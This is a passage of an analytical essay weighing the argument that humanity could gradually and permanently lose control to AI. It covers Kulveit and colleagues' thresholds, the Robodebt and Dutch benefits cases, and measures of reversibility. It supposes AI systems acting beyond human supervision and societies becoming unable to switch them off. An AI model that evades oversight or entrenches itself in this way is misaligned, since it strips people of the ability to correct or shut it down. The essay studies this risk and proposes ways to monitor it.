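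In that model, economic power passes to the people who control the AI. This could be terrible for everyone else, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners could lose power too, because AI companies would act in ways too fast and complicated for anyone to supervise. They cite the English landowners, who started out rich but lost power to industrialists. Because the landowners lost power to other people, the example shows only that wealth doesn't guarantee lasting power.

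### The missing threshold

Kulveit and colleagues leave to further research the question of how much influence people can lose before the loss becomes permanent, and Kasirzadeh also leaves her thresholds for later work. A danger can be real before anyone can measure it, as with the safety boundary in Rasmussen's account of accidents. But without a known threshold, a regulator can't tell whether a society is close to it or decades away.

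*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and permanently lose any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI isn't enough to meet this definition, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. But measuring influence still involves judgements about which kinds matter and whose interests count.

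*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) explains how dependence on AI might turn into permanent loss. Societies can't switch off their power grids without immense harm, and the same could become true of AI in markets, infrastructure and the military. Switching it off would still be possible, though, and a country might accept the harm if the alternative were bad enough, as countries do in wars.

Nobody has measured these things, so numerical forecasts are mostly personal judgements. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. No model in this literature comes close to establishing such a figure.

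### What the smaller cases support

Smaller cases give the argument some support, because they show that harm can build up while each check on it passes, and that it can take years to correct even when the warnings are clear. Robodebt continued for about five years after the first legal advice against it, and the Dutch all-or-nothing rule lasted about as long after the Eindhoven case.

These smaller cases don't show that correction fails for good. Courts, journalists and inquiries eventually forced both governments to change course and compensate many of the victims, and the flash crash was over within minutes. In all these cases, the people who put things right worked in institutions that the failure had left mostly intact. The argument about catastrophe concerns what happens when those institutions fail too, and the smaller cases can't test that.

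Robodebt counts somewhat against the first step of the argument. The government didn't depend much on the labour or taxes of people who were out of work, yet those people eventually won. But they had help from lawyers, judges and voters on whom the government did depend, so Kulveit and colleagues could also cite the case as support.

The known cases also can't show how often correction fails. Researchers know about Robodebt because people exposed it and an inquiry published the documents. If other schemes did similar harm and nobody corrected them, there would probably be no official report to study.

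### What would raise or lower the probability

Slow correction matters more when people are losing the ability to go back. Suppose a benefits office automates its decisions, and each year a fifth of the remaining staff who can make them by hand leave. If the office needs at least half the original number to return to the old method, it falls below that after about three years. If correction took five years, as with Robodebt, only a third would remain. If a tenth left each year instead, 59% would remain after five years and the office could still switch back. The office could also train new staff, so falling below half would make recovery slower and more expensive but not impossible.

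Several observations would bear on the larger argument:

| What to observe | Would raise the probability | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of consequential automated decisions that people can still reverse | It falls as automation spreads | It stays high as automation spreads |
| Time from first credible complaint to correction | It grows from one scandal to the next | It shrinks, for example because agencies publish their error rates |
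| Attempts to switch off a major system | Operators find that they can't do without it | They succeed at a tolerable cost |
| Governments that come to live on taxes from AI companies | They start to ignore voters | They remain as responsive as before |
| Police, courts and armies | Machines take over jobs in which a human could refuse an order | Humans keep those jobs |
| Countries or companies that limit AI | They fall behind and drop the limits | They stay competitive, or persuade others to adopt the same limits |

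An observation should change someone's estimate only if it is more likely on one view than the other. Suppose a person puts the probability of permanent disempowerment at 10%, and thinks repeated failures to switch off major systems would be twice as likely if the argument were right as if it were wrong. Seeing such failures should raise her estimate to about 18%. Rising wages should hardly change it, because both sides expect them at first.

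Kulveit and colleagues suggest further measures, such as AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. These are useful but ambiguous. For example, a company that delegates 90% of its decisions but can overturn any of them may have more control than one that delegates half and can overturn none. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real-world use of language models, warns that deferring to AI isn't necessarily a problem, but becomes one in cases such as when it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality.

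These figures may never show a sudden jump. Tomašev and colleagues similarly note that the abilities of large networks of AI agents may emerge at no clear moment, and recommend watching trends as well as thresholds. Reversibility is probably the easiest trend to start measuring now. Each year a regulator could pick 200 automated decisions at random from a large operator, order its staff to reverse them on a test copy of its records, and publish how many they reversed and how long it took. The regulator should choose the decisions itself, since the operator would choose ones that are easy to reverse.
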